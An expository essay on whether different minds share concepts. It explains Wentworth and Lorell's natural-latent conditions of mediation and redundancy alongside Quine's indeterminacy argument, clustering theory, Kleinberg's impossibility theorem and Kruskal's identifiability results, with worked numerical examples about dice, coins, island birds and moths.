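# Do different minds share concepts? Clusters, naturality conditions and the evidence

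## What would it mean for two agents to have the same concept?

Philosophers of language have long asked whether different minds share concepts, and psychologists and researchers who study artificial neural networks have taken up the question more recently. An agent here is anything that learns a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses it to make predictions, such as a toddler, a botanist or a piece of software. Two agents can predict the same world equally well and still describe it internally in different terms. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who research AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argue that some concepts nevertheless match from one agent to another, and that a few conditions on the agents' models are enough to prove it.

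*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay from this line of work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob both watch a long run of numbers from 1 to 6. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a single biased die. Her model has one unknown, the bias, meaning the probabilities of the six faces. Bob has trained a large neural network on the same numbers, and its forecasts of the next roll now closely match Alice's.

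Alice's bias is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity inside a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observables, the things both agents predict. Bob's network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way from input to forecast, and none of them is labelled "bias". Could some pattern among those activations be the same thing as Alice's bias?

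A workable test is that two latents are equivalent if each can be worked out from the other, exactly or with little uncertainty left over. If the activations are enough to work out the bias, and the bias is enough to work out the activations, then the two carry the same information in different formats, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

Alice splits the run into the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. Once she knows the die's bias, the first hundred don't help her predict the next hundred any better. She can also estimate the bias fairly well from either hundred alone. Suppose a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that also account for everything the two halves have in common. Those activations must encode at least the bias, possibly mixed with other information. If the researcher instead finds activations that one can estimate from either half alone, the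 bias must determine them, though they may contain less information than the bias does, such as only the rate at which the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations with both properties are equivalent to the bias, up to a small error. This follows from a short theorem about the two properties, which Wentworth and Lorell call the naturality conditions. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about these two hundred numbers, not about the rest of the world.

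### Quine's doubt, and the fact that language works

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic reason to doubt that "the same concept" means anything definite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains his argument. A linguist is studying a language entirely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". She writes down "rabbit", then checks the guess by pointing at more rabbits, and at an owl, and noting when the speaker assents. A second linguist, watching the same scenes, writes down "undetached rabbit part". Pointing can't show which translation is right, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Asking whether the ear is the same gavagai as the foot doesn't help either, because the phrase that the first linguist translates as "is the same as"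 could mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the answer fits both translations.

Quine held that there is no fact about which dictionary is right, which is a stronger claim than that we can't tell. Noam Chomsky objected that every science faces the same problem, since any body of data fits more than one theory, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about the things being studied. Quine replied that translation stays open even after we have settled on a complete theory of nature. His reply depends on his view that only facts about observable behaviour are relevant to translation, so a critic who also admits facts about what goes on inside the speaker's head can resist it.

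Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a milder thesis that they also credit to Quine: different models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have radically different internal structure. Alice and Bob are in this situation, but unlike Quine's linguists, someone comparing them can inspect the internals of both models. The standard of sameness is also coarser than the one Quine had in mind. "There is a rabbit here" and "there is an attached rabbit part here" are true on exactly the same occasions, so the truth of each determines the truth of the other, and by the test above they count as one concept. A proof about Alice and Bob therefore does not refute Quine's conclusion about reference, because it concerns a level of detail at which his two linguists agree.

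The everyday fact that language works counts against the sceptic. Wentworth and Lorell put it first in their case that concepts converge in practice, ahead of the signs of convergence between people and neural networks and among the networks themselves. By itself it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Quine accepted it. He thought translation was perfectly possible for practical purposes, and he compared people who grow up with one language to bushes clipped into identical elephants, with the twigs running differently inside each. For example, a colour-blind man can learn to call the right things red by using cues his neighbours never use.

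Correction alone does not easily explain how quickly children learn words. An adult points at a cow and says "cow", and the toddler then points at another cow. If toddlers grouped things very differently from adults, their first guesses would usually be wrong, and they would need long correction for every noun. But babies pick up new words from a handful of examples, so Wentworth and Lorell infer that children must do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before they hear the word.

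### A unit for "nearly the same"

In practice, two agents' concepts will rarely match perfectly, so we need to measure how much uncertainty one agent's concept leaves about the other's. Information theory has several such measures, all expressed in bits, and one example can illustrate them.

A bag holds two bent coins. One lands heads 90% of the time, the other 10%. Somebody draws a coin without looking and flips it twice. The identity of the coin is the latent, and the two flips are the observables. For a person who doesn't know which coin it is, a head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%. A person who knows it is the heads-heavy coin puts that chance at 90% regardless of the first flip. The flips are conditionally independent given the latent, which means that neither flip helps someone who knows the latent predict the other.

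Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with a 5% chance of tails has only 0.286 bits, because heads is nearly always the right guess.

Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Before any flips, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin came from the bag. One flip reduces this to 0.469 bits, and a second reduces it to 0.258.

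Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. It equals Σ p log₂(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to the same outcome. The order of the distributions matters, since the divergence is 1.198 bits when P is the fair coin and Q is the coin with 5% tails, but 0.714 bits when they are swapped. KL divergence is also a good measure of dependence. For two flips of a coin from the bag, we can compare the true probabilities of the four possible results with what they would be if the flips were independent. The divergence is 0.320 bits, but it is zero for someone who knows which coin is being flipped.

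Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence to measure how far a latent is from making the observables independent, and conditional entropy to measure how nearly one latent determines another. Two latents are exactly equivalent when each has zero conditional entropy given the other. If Alice and Bob each have a yes-or-no label, and Alice can predict Bob's from hers correctly 19 times out of 20, whichever value hers takes, then the conditional entropy of his label given hers is 0.286 bits.

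### What can a word attach to?

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) presents the problem of shared concepts as a problem about words. Carol is telling a story and says that the fox jumped. Alice and Bob each update their own model of the story by turning her words into values of variables in that model. Alice and Bob might be idealised learners, each of which has found the shortest computer program that reproduces its observations. If they run on slightly different machines, the two programs can have different variables inside, and it is then unclear what it would mean for Alice and Bob to agree about the fox.

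Wentworth and Lorell set three requirements for the class of things that words could attach to. It must be rich enough to represent the meanings of most everyday words. It must be small enough that a child can tie a word to the right member after a handful of examples. And there must be some way to show that one agent's members are equivalent to another's, provided the two agents live in the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell also want an account that is plausible as a rough description of thinking and does not assume one particular mathematical form for everyone's model. They would count any class that meets these requirements as progress, even if it is not the uniquely correct one.

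The second demand comes from a counting argument. Suppose that a child sees a picture of one million bits at any moment, and that a word like "cow" could mean any rule that answers yes or no for every possible picture. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a rule can give either answer for each one independently, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Identifying one of N equally likely rules takes log₂ N bits of information, which here is 2^1,000,000 bits. An example labeled yes or no supplies at most one bit, so the child would need about 2^1,000,000 examples to learn one word. That number has 301,030 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

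Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), using the example of learning what "good day for tennis" means. Each day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), which makes 24 kinds of day and 2^24, or 16,777,216, ways to sort them into good and bad. A learner who is open to all of these ways has to see every kind of day, because knowing whether 23 kinds are good or bad doesn't determine the 24th. The reference entry on the subject at LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, gives the general rule that n yes-or-no properties allow 2^n descriptions and 2^(2^n) concepts.

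| What the learner observes | Possible items | Possible yes-or-no concepts | Bits needed to pick one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| A day, in the tennis example | 24 | 16,777,216 | 24 |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 2^(2^40) | about 1.1 trillion |
| A picture of 1,000,000 bits | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) | 2^1,000,000 |

The solution is to consider fewer rules. If the tennis learner allows only rules of the form "warm and humid, whatever the sky and the wind", there are 109 candidates, counting the rule that no day is good. Seven well-chosen examples, each halving the number of candidates, are enough to settle on one. But the learner can no longer represent "sunny or warm", which is a sensible rule. Here the demand for few candidates conflicts with the demand for richness. Yudkowsky concluded that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", where inductive bias is a learner's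 leaning toward some rules before it sees any evidence.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the set of possible word meanings must itself be small, which is slightly stronger than the count supports. The calculation treats all the rules as equally likely. A child could in principle leave every rule open and still learn quickly, if she gave nearly all of her initial probability to a few rules and the adults around her favoured the same few. A real child also doesn't start from raw pictures. By the time she hears the word "dog", she already has concepts such as object, animal, head and leg, which leave her far fewer distinctions to choose among. But how she acquired those concepts also needs explaining. In both cases, something narrows the child's options before she hears the word, and it must narrow them to roughly the same range as the adult's. Explaining how children learn words therefore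 leads to the third demand, equivalence across agents.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that a word can attach to a cluster of similar things, or more exactly to the latent variable that records which cluster an item belongs to. Two agents who make the same predictions have equivalent labels if an item's features are independent of one another within each cluster and if one can recover the label while ignoring any single feature.

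Part of the motive for asking is practical. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks want to translate what they find into human concepts, but *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* says they are guessing, because nobody has a precise account of what a human concept is. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a second reason. The things people care about, such as friends or handsome trees, are latents in human models of the world, and people cared about them long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. A machine that is supposed to act on human values would need to have the same latents in its own model. However, a guarantee that two agents share latents covers only those that meet its conditions. A network may also compute with latents that have no human counterpart, and a researcher who translated only the familiar ones could miss what the network does with the others.

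## Does the world come in clusters that every learner would find?

Two people can attach a word to the same cluster only if both have found that cluster. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal therefore depends on how much the clusters are determined by the world and how much by the learner's way of looking for them.

### Points in thingspace

Their starting picture, that words point to clusters in thingspace, goes back to essays by Yudkowsky. In thingspace, each thing is a point and each feature is an axis. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduces the idea with colours. We can't easily tell by looking how much closer blue is to blue-green than to red. But if we write each colour as amounts of red, green and blue light, blue is 0:0:5, blue-green is 0:3:2 and red is 5:0:0, and we can calculate that blue is 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red.

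A robin is a point in a space with axes for its tail colour, its top flying speed, its DNA and anything else one could know about it. Robins and sparrows lie in the dense middle of the bird cluster, penguins and ostriches form smaller groups further out, and Abraham Lincoln is very far from all of them. In Yudkowsky's account, the cluster of real birds exists first, and people form the category "bird" by noticing it.

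If this is right, a child already has the clusters when she hears a new word. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* estimates that attaching words to the clusters takes about one labelled example each, as long as they don't overlap much.

The choice of axes is a weak point, however. Yudkowsky gave thingspace an axis for every possible attribute, including ones that overlap, such as mass, volume and density. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* he concedes that thingspace may therefore be too poorly defined to have a size. Overlapping axes also make distances poorly defined. A learner who records an animal's weight, mass and footprint depth in effect counts heaviness three times, and will find elephants further from mice than a learner who records it once.

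### What holds a cluster together?

Philosophers of science reached a similar idea when they tried to explain why some categories, such as "robin", support predictions about new cases while others, such as "things bought on a Tuesday", do not. From the late 1980s the American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds, and biological species in particular, are homeostatic property clusters. Members of such a kind have most of the properties in the cluster, but no single property is essential, so a robin without a red breast is still a robin. Some mechanism keeps the properties together. Robins tend to have red breasts, brown backs and a certain song because they interbreed, descend from the same ancestors and develop in similar ways.

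Matthew Slater's 2015 article "Natural Kindness" drops the requirement that a mechanism hold the properties of a cluster together. His "stable property cluster" requires only that having some of the properties makes the rest likely, and that this holds reliably as circumstances vary. Electrons show why one might prefer this weaker requirement. Every electron has the same mass and the same charge, so a physicist can infer one from the other, but nobody has found a mechanism that holds the two together.

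Each account resembles one half of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. If a few of a bird's properties make the rest likely, as Slater requires, then a few will usually be enough to identify its kind. Boyd's mechanism is like a latent variable that explains why the properties go together, but he does not require them to be independent within the kind. Large robins have longer wings and heavier bodies than small ones, so someone who knows that a bird is a robin can predict its weight better after measuring its wings. A species can therefore be a kind by Boyd's standard and still fail the independence condition. Boyd also thought that the right kinds depend partly on what scientists in a given field are trying to explain, so his realism about kinds doesn't imply a single list of clusters for everyone.

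### How a mixture model finds clusters

Statisticians often look for clusters with a mixture model, which treats each item as a draw from one of several clusters. Each cluster has its own share of the items and its own distribution of features. With k clusters, the probability of an item x is

f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x) + … + πₖfₖ(x),

where π₁ is the share of the first cluster and f₁ is its distribution. A learner who knew which items belonged together could easily estimate the distributions, and one who knew the distributions could easily sort the items. At the start the learner knows neither. The usual solution, the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, is to guess one and use it to improve the other.

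Suppose six shells measure 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 cm. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that there are two clusters of equal size and that the lengths in each cluster follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Then only the two centres are unknown.

1. Guess the centres, for example 1 cm and 3 cm, which is a bad guess.
2. Work out the probability that each shell belongs to each cluster if the guess is right. The 1 cm shell belongs to the first cluster with a probability of 88%, the 2 cm shell with 50% and the 3 cm shell with 12%. For the longer shells the probability is practically zero.
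3. Move each centre to the average length of all the shells, weighted by these probabilities. The centres are now at 1.49 and 6.17 cm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The centres move to 1.99 and 7.97 cm, then to 2.00 and 8.00 cm, and stay there.

In practice the third step also re-estimates each cluster's share and spread. No round makes the data less probable under the model, but the process can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. This can happen with two narrow clusters and four items at the corners of a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. If the first guess places the centres side by side, the algorithm pairs the two items on the left and the two on the right. If it places one centre above the other, the algorithm pairs the top two and the bottom two and stops there, although the first pairing fits better. Trying many starting points and keeping the best result removes much of this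 problem.

Choosing the number of clusters is harder. An extra cluster never makes the best fit worse, so statisticians subtract a penalty for each one, and different penalties favour different numbers. In *What are the true clusters?*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2015) points out the deeper difficulty that no real population follows a mixture of bell curves exactly. If the true distribution differs slightly from a mixture with few clusters, he explains, a mixture with more clusters can match it as closely as one likes. The larger mixture's clusters may be quite different from the original ones, and it could take a huge dataset to tell the two distributions apart.

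The clusters found also depend on the algorithm. The popular k-means method looks for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from items to their nearest centre. A common example of its failings is a ball of points surrounded by a wide ring, with a gap between them. Most people see two clusters, the ball and the ring, but k-means with two centres divides the points differently. Hennig replies that the longest distances in the data are between points on opposite sides of the ring, so anyone who wants members of a cluster to be close together has reason to reject the division that looks obvious.

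Wentworth and Lorell allow their two agents, Alice and Bob, to use different algorithms, starting points or samples of the same data. The two trained models only have to agree on the probabilities of new items.

### Why similarity alone does not settle it

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that, as far as logic is concerned, a swan is no more like another swan than it is like a duckling. In his "ugly duckling theorem", any way of picking out some of the objects counts as a property. Two swans and a duckling have eight properties, since each property either includes or excludes each bird. The two swans share exactly two of these, "is a swan" and "is one of these birds". The first swan and the duckling also share exactly two, "is not the second swan" and "is one of these birds". With n objects, every pair shares 2^(n−2) properties, because a property that includes both members of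 the pair can include or exclude each of the other objects.

To count the swans as more alike, a learner has to give some properties more weight than others. The theorem leaves open whether different learners use the same weights. Two people with similar eyes and similar needs might well use the same ones, but the agreement between their clusters would then come partly from what the two people have in common.

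Even learners who agree on every distance may not agree on the clusters. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered all methods that take the distances between items and return one division of the items into clusters. He asked for three properties that seem hard to refuse:

- **Scale-invariance.** Measuring in feet instead of metres makes no difference to the clusters.
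- **Richness.** For every possible division of the items, there are some distances that produce it.
- **Consistency.** If items in the same cluster move closer together, and items in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

No method has all three properties. Suppose one did. By richness, it leaves every item in a cluster of its own for some set of distances. By consistency, it must do the same whenever all the distances are larger than these. But we can scale up any set of distances until they are all larger, and by scale-invariance this doesn't change the result. So the method always leaves every item on its own, which contradicts richness. Kleinberg proved something stronger, that a scale-invariant and consistent method can never produce two divisions where one is a finer version of the other.

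A clustering method can have any two of the three properties. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, which keeps joining the two closest clusters until it meets a stopping rule. The method lacks only richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, only scale-invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data.

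Most replies to Kleinberg object to the consistency condition. When items in one cluster move closer together, they may form two tight clumps, but a consistent method must still keep them in one cluster. One remedy is to let the cluster split. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) notes in its review of the replies that methods of this kind can also be scale-invariant and almost rich, if they don't have to be able to put every item in its own cluster. Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman proposed in 2008 that the axioms should apply to a measure of clustering quality instead of the clustering method. Others use the three properties only to describe how methods differ, without expecting any method to have them all.

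A recent reply concerns learners who sort things into nested categories, as people do with robins, birds and animals. If a cluster develops two clumps, such a learner can keep the cluster and add the clumps inside it. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) proved that versions of Kleinberg's properties for nested clusters are compatible, and that infinitely many methods satisfy them all. Some pairs of these methods disagree so much that no single hierarchy could contain the clusters of both.

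But all the methods in any finite group of them will find a cluster if it is separated well enough from everything else. Kuroda and colleagues measure this separation by comparing the longest distance inside the cluster with the shortest distance from a member to an outsider. No degree of separation is enough for every possible method, because for any cluster some method is strict enough to reject it. Learners of this sort will therefore agree about sharply separated clusters, but how sharp the separation must be depends on who the learners are.

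Repeating a clustering on a fresh sample tests whether the result is stable, not whether the clusters are correct. "A Sober Look at Clustering Stability" (Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál, 2006) covers methods that, like k-means, look for the clustering with the best score. It shows that, with enough data, the result is stable if there is a single best clustering and unstable if several tie. For example, if the items are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two centres will cut the line in the middle every time, although there is no gap there. Two agents who use the same method could agree about that boundary indefinitely, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the world is divided there.

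### What are the clusters for?

Hennig concludes that there is no single true clustering, because people cluster things for different purposes. An image library that represents each group with one picture needs groups whose members all resemble that picture. A biologist looking for species can't insist on this, since a species may vary a great deal in size and be spread over a continent. Social classes look different depending on whether one measures wealth, education, occupation or, as Marx did, ownership of the means of production.

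Hennig lists thirteen things that people may want from clusters, such as small distances within them, large gaps between them, and stability. These aims can conflict, even for someone who knows the probability of every possible item. One of his examples is a population made from five bell curves. Two of the curves overlap so much that the whole has only four peaks, and with a suitable cutoff there are only three separate regions of high density. The best k-means solution with five centres gives yet another grouping. So Alice and Bob could agree on every prediction about this population and still disagree about whether it has three, four or five clusters.

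He does not think clusters are arbitrary, since observation can force some distinctions on us whatever we hoped to find. But he thinks researchers must say what kind of cluster they want before they can ask whether a method has found it.

Wentworth and Lorell's proof requires features to be roughly independent within clusters, which is the eleventh item on Hennig's list. This is a reasonable requirement if the purpose is prediction, because a learner predicting an item's hidden features then needs to remember only the cluster label, not the visible features. Choosing prediction as the purpose therefore removes much of the freedom that Hennig describes, but someone must still show that only one set of clusters meets the requirement.

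### Why three features can succeed where two fail

The strongest evidence for unique clusters comes from a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) extended it to many kinds of mixture in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*. They ask whether someone who knew the exact probability of every combination of features could work out the clusters from it, assuming the features are independent within each cluster.

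With two features, the answer is no. Suppose 41% of the birds on an island have both a crest and a song, 41% have neither, 9% have only a crest and 9% only a song. Each row of the table below describes two clusters, A and B, within which crest and song are independent.

| Explanation | Birds in cluster A | Crested birds in A and in B | Singing birds in A and in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
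| 2 | 50% | 100% and 0% | 82% and 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 98% and 18% | 100% and 16.7% |

All three explanations reproduce the four percentages exactly. For instance, the share of birds with both features is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41 in the first explanation and 0.5 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.41 in the second. But they imply different cluster probabilities for individual birds. A bird with a crest and no song is equally likely to belong to either cluster under the first explanation, certainly belongs to A under the second, and certainly belongs to B under the third.

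The observations are too few to determine the two clusters, because four percentages that add up to 100 contain only three independent numbers, and describing the clusters takes five. Kruskal pointed out that features with more than two possible values don't solve the problem, because a table of two features can still be decomposed in more than one way.

A third feature can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the first one is correct, and that 90% of the birds in A and 10% of those in B nest on the ground. Then 82% of crested birds sing, 82% nest on the ground, and 73% do both. If the second explanation were correct, the crested birds would be exactly the members of A, so singing and nesting on the ground would be independent among them, and only 67% would do both. The third explanation fails too, because no pair of nesting rates makes it fit all the percentages.

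Kruskal's theorem gives a general condition. For each feature, write one row per cluster, listing the probabilities of the feature's possible values in that cluster. A set of rows is linearly independent if no row is a weighted sum of the others, where weights may be negative. The feature's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is independent. With three features and r clusters, the probabilities of the observations determine the size of each cluster and all the rows, except for the clusters' names, if

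I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For two clusters, the Kruskal ranks of the three features must sum to 6, which means that each feature must be distributed differently in the two clusters. For three clusters, the sum must be at least 8. A yes-or-no feature has a Kruskal rank of at most 2, so three such features reach at most 6, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Allman and colleagues get around this limit by combining many features into three groups and treating each group as one feature with many values. They show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no features are enough for r clusters, where the brackets mean rounding up, so four clusters need 5 features and a thousand need 21. There are exceptions, such as two clusters with identical features, but a mixture chosen at random has zero probability of being one. For continuous features such as length, three are enough for any number of clusters, provided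 that each feature's distributions in the different clusters are linearly independent. The distributions don't have to be bell curves.

Counting knowns and unknowns, as in the island example, isn't a reliable substitute for these conditions. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three clusters and four yes-or-no features, in which the observations supply 15 independent numbers and the clusters have only 14 unknowns, but the observations still don't determine the clusters.

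If Alice and Bob both use models of this kind with the same number of clusters, their models meet the conditions, and their predictions agree exactly, then they have the same clusters, whatever algorithms they used to find them. These assumptions are demanding because the theorem takes the number of clusters as given and requires exact probabilities, whereas real learners have only samples.

Alice and Bob may also label an item differently even if they have the same clusters. On the island, if the first explanation is correct and they have seen only crests and songs, both will think a crested bird without a song is equally likely to belong to A or B. If each has to choose a label, they may choose differently. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add the redundancy condition, which requires that one can still recover the label after leaving out any single feature. With this condition, they no longer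 need to assume that the two agents have the same number of clusters.

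## Why do the naturality conditions guarantee a match?

The proof that Alice's and Bob's labels match is a few lines long. Wentworth and Lorell require the two agents to agree on both the probabilities of the observables and how to divide what they observe into separate pieces, such as the individual features of an animal. Beyond that, the result depends only on the two naturality conditions, mediation and redundancy.

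### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M mediates between the observables X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ if they are independent of one another for anyone who knows M. In symbols, for every value m of M,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | m) = P(x₁ | m) × P(x₂ | m) × … × P(xₙ | m).

The bias of Alice's die, for example, mediates between its rolls. If the observables are only approximately independent given M, the mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one in which they would be exactly independent given M. With two observables, this equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | M), which is the number of bits of information X₁ gives about X₂ to someone who knows M.

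Each agent's latent only has to mediate according to that agent's own model. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed this when a reader asked whether the observables also had to be independent in some more objective sense.

A latent R is redundant if some of the observables are enough to determine it. In the strong form, each observable is enough on its own, so there are functions f₁, …, fₙ with R = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ). In Wentworth and Lorell's example, any small patch of a bicycle's frame in a photograph is enough to tell the bicycle's colour. The redundancy error is the largest of the conditional entropies H(R | Xᵢ).

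The weak form requires only that R can still be worked out when any one observable is missing. This suits the die better, because a single roll reveals very little about the bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give practically the same estimate as the full thousand.

Some latents meet only one of the conditions. The colour of the bicycle doesn't explain everything that two patches have in common, since a shadow may darken both. The temperature of a settled gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. You can measure it precisely in any chunk that holds enough molecules. And because molecules move chaotically, the detailed state of one chunk reveals almost nothing about that of a distant one, apart from the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell present the gas as an intuitive example and don't calculate its errors. They expect the same of any quantity that a process conserves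 while it scrambles everything else. For instance, the amount of dye in a sealed jar of water would link the jar's state now to its state much later.

### A label with three noisy features

Suppose a field has two equally common species of moth, A and B. Moths of species A usually have spotted wings, feathery antennae and a pale body, and moths of species B usually have none of these. Each feature matches the species with 95% probability, independently of the other two. Alice's latent is the species label.

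The features are independent within each species, so the species label mediates exactly. For someone who doesn't know the species, seeing spotted wings raises the chance of feathery antennae from 50% to 90.5%.

Redundancy holds only approximately, because no set of features reveals the species for certain:

| Features observed | Uncertainty left about the species |
|---|---|
| None | 1 bit |
| One | 0.286 bits |
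| Two | 0.120 bits |
| All three | 0.043 bits |

The figure for two features is an average over all moths. In 90.5% of moths, the two features point to the same species, which is then 99.7% certain, leaving 0.027 bits of uncertainty. In the other 9.5%, the features point to different species, leaving one bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.905 × 0.027 + 0.095 × 1 ≈ 0.120 bits.

The redundancy error of Alice's label is therefore 0.286 bits in the strong form and 0.120 bits in the weak form. A more lenient measure counts only the uncertainty added by leaving out one of the three features. The uncertainty rises from 0.043 to 0.120 bits, an increase of about 0.077 bits.

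*Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* calls latents that pass the lenient test "stochastic" and those that pass the stricter one "deterministic". One of its readers illustrated the difference with a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. If both signs change at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, so the temperature passes the lenient test. It fails the strict test because neither sign reveals the exact temperature. A coarser latent, which records only whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror, passes both. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper uses the strict measure.

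### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if M mediates between some observables and R is redundant over the same observables, then M determines R. In the simplest case, with two observables X₁ and X₂, M must contain everything they have in common, because otherwise they would still be dependent given M. One can work out R from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so R is something they have in common.

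There is a short proof of the match when both conditions hold exactly and the variables take discrete values, as the moths' features do. The proof needs only the weak form of redundancy, which the strong form implies.

1. Fix a value of M. The features are now independent, so we can mix the features of possible items and get another possible item. If M allows a spotted moth with a pale body and a plain moth with a dark body, it also allows a spotted moth with a dark body.
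2. Change one feature of a possible item. The value of R stays the same, because the other features are enough to work it out and they haven't changed.
3. By changing one feature at a time, we can get from any possible item to any other. R therefore has the same value for all of them.

So each value of M allows only one value of R. The first step needs the independence. If every spotted moth were pale and every plain moth dark, we couldn't get from one sort to the other by changing one feature at a time, and R could differ between them. The theorem also needs at least two observables. With only one, there is no other observable for it to depend on, so any latent counts as a mediator, even one that never varies.

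When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. For two observables, let ε be the mediation error of M, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁ and X₂ respectively. Then

H(R | M) ≤ ε + δ₁ + δ₂.

*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the theorem as a problem about entropies, which allows a proof of a few lines:

1. H(R | M) = H(R | M, X₁) + I(R; X₁ | M). This splits the uncertainty about R into the part that remains after seeing X₁ and the part that X₁ removes.
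2. The part that remains is at most δ₁, because knowing M as well as X₁ can't increase the average uncertainty.
3. I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(R, X₂; X₁ | M), because X₁ reveals at least as much about R and X₂ together as about R alone.
4. I(R, X₂; X₁ | M) = I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂). The first term is the mediation error ε. The second is at most δ₂, because X₁ can't remove more uncertainty about R than X₂ has left.

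Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams in Appendix C of their paper. They start from a diagram with arrows from M to X₁ and from M to X₂, which represents mediation, and attach one copy of R to X₁ and another to X₂. A lemma shows that the first copy adds at most δ₁ to the error and the second at most δ₂. The two copies are now independent given M, which is possible only if M determines R, since otherwise one copy would still carry information about the other. The algebraic proof is quicker to check, but the rules for diagrams also apply to larger networks of variables. Neither proof assumes anything about how R and M are related apart from the observables.

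For the moths, we can treat the wings as one observable and the antennae and body together as the other. The redundancy errors of the species label are then 0.286 and 0.120 bits, so any exact mediator leaves at most 0.406 bits of uncertainty about the species. This is a weak guarantee for a label with only 1 bit of entropy, but the actual uncertainty can be much lower. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same model, and each looks at all three features and then picks a species at random with the model's probabilities. Their labels agree 98.6% of the time, which leaves 0.105 bits of uncertainty.

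If the moths had six features of the same quality, we could divide the features into two groups of three. Each group would leave 0.043 bits of uncertainty, and the bound would fall to 0.085 bits. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500, because their bound for many separate observables grows with the number of observables.

They also work out one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

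Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for about 6% of the possible biases it is unclear which side will come up more often. In those cases the median has about 1 bit of entropy. Wentworth and Lorell's simplified bound counts the larger redundancy error twice and gives about 0.12 bits. Adding the two actual errors, 0 and 0.058, halves the bound. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is lower still, about 0.04 bits, because the bias predicts the first batch better than another batch does.

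### What Alice and Bob can conclude

The theorem places different demands on the two agents. If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, then Bob's determines Alice's, whatever else his contains. A natural latent meets both demands, which has three consequences:

- Every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator.
- It determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent.
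- If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each determines the other, so the two are equivalent.

The equivalence can fail if only one of them has a natural latent. Suppose Bob sorts the same moths into four clusters by dividing each species into moths with spotted wings and moths with plain ones. The features are still independent within each cluster, so he predicts as well as Alice. His label determines hers, since he only has to ignore the wings, but her label leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about his.

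Bob could discover the excess detail without knowing anything about Alice's clusters. Someone who can't see a moth's wings has 0.406 bits of uncertainty about Bob's label and 0.120 bits about Alice's. Bob's label fails the redundancy condition much more badly because it includes a detail that only one feature reveals.

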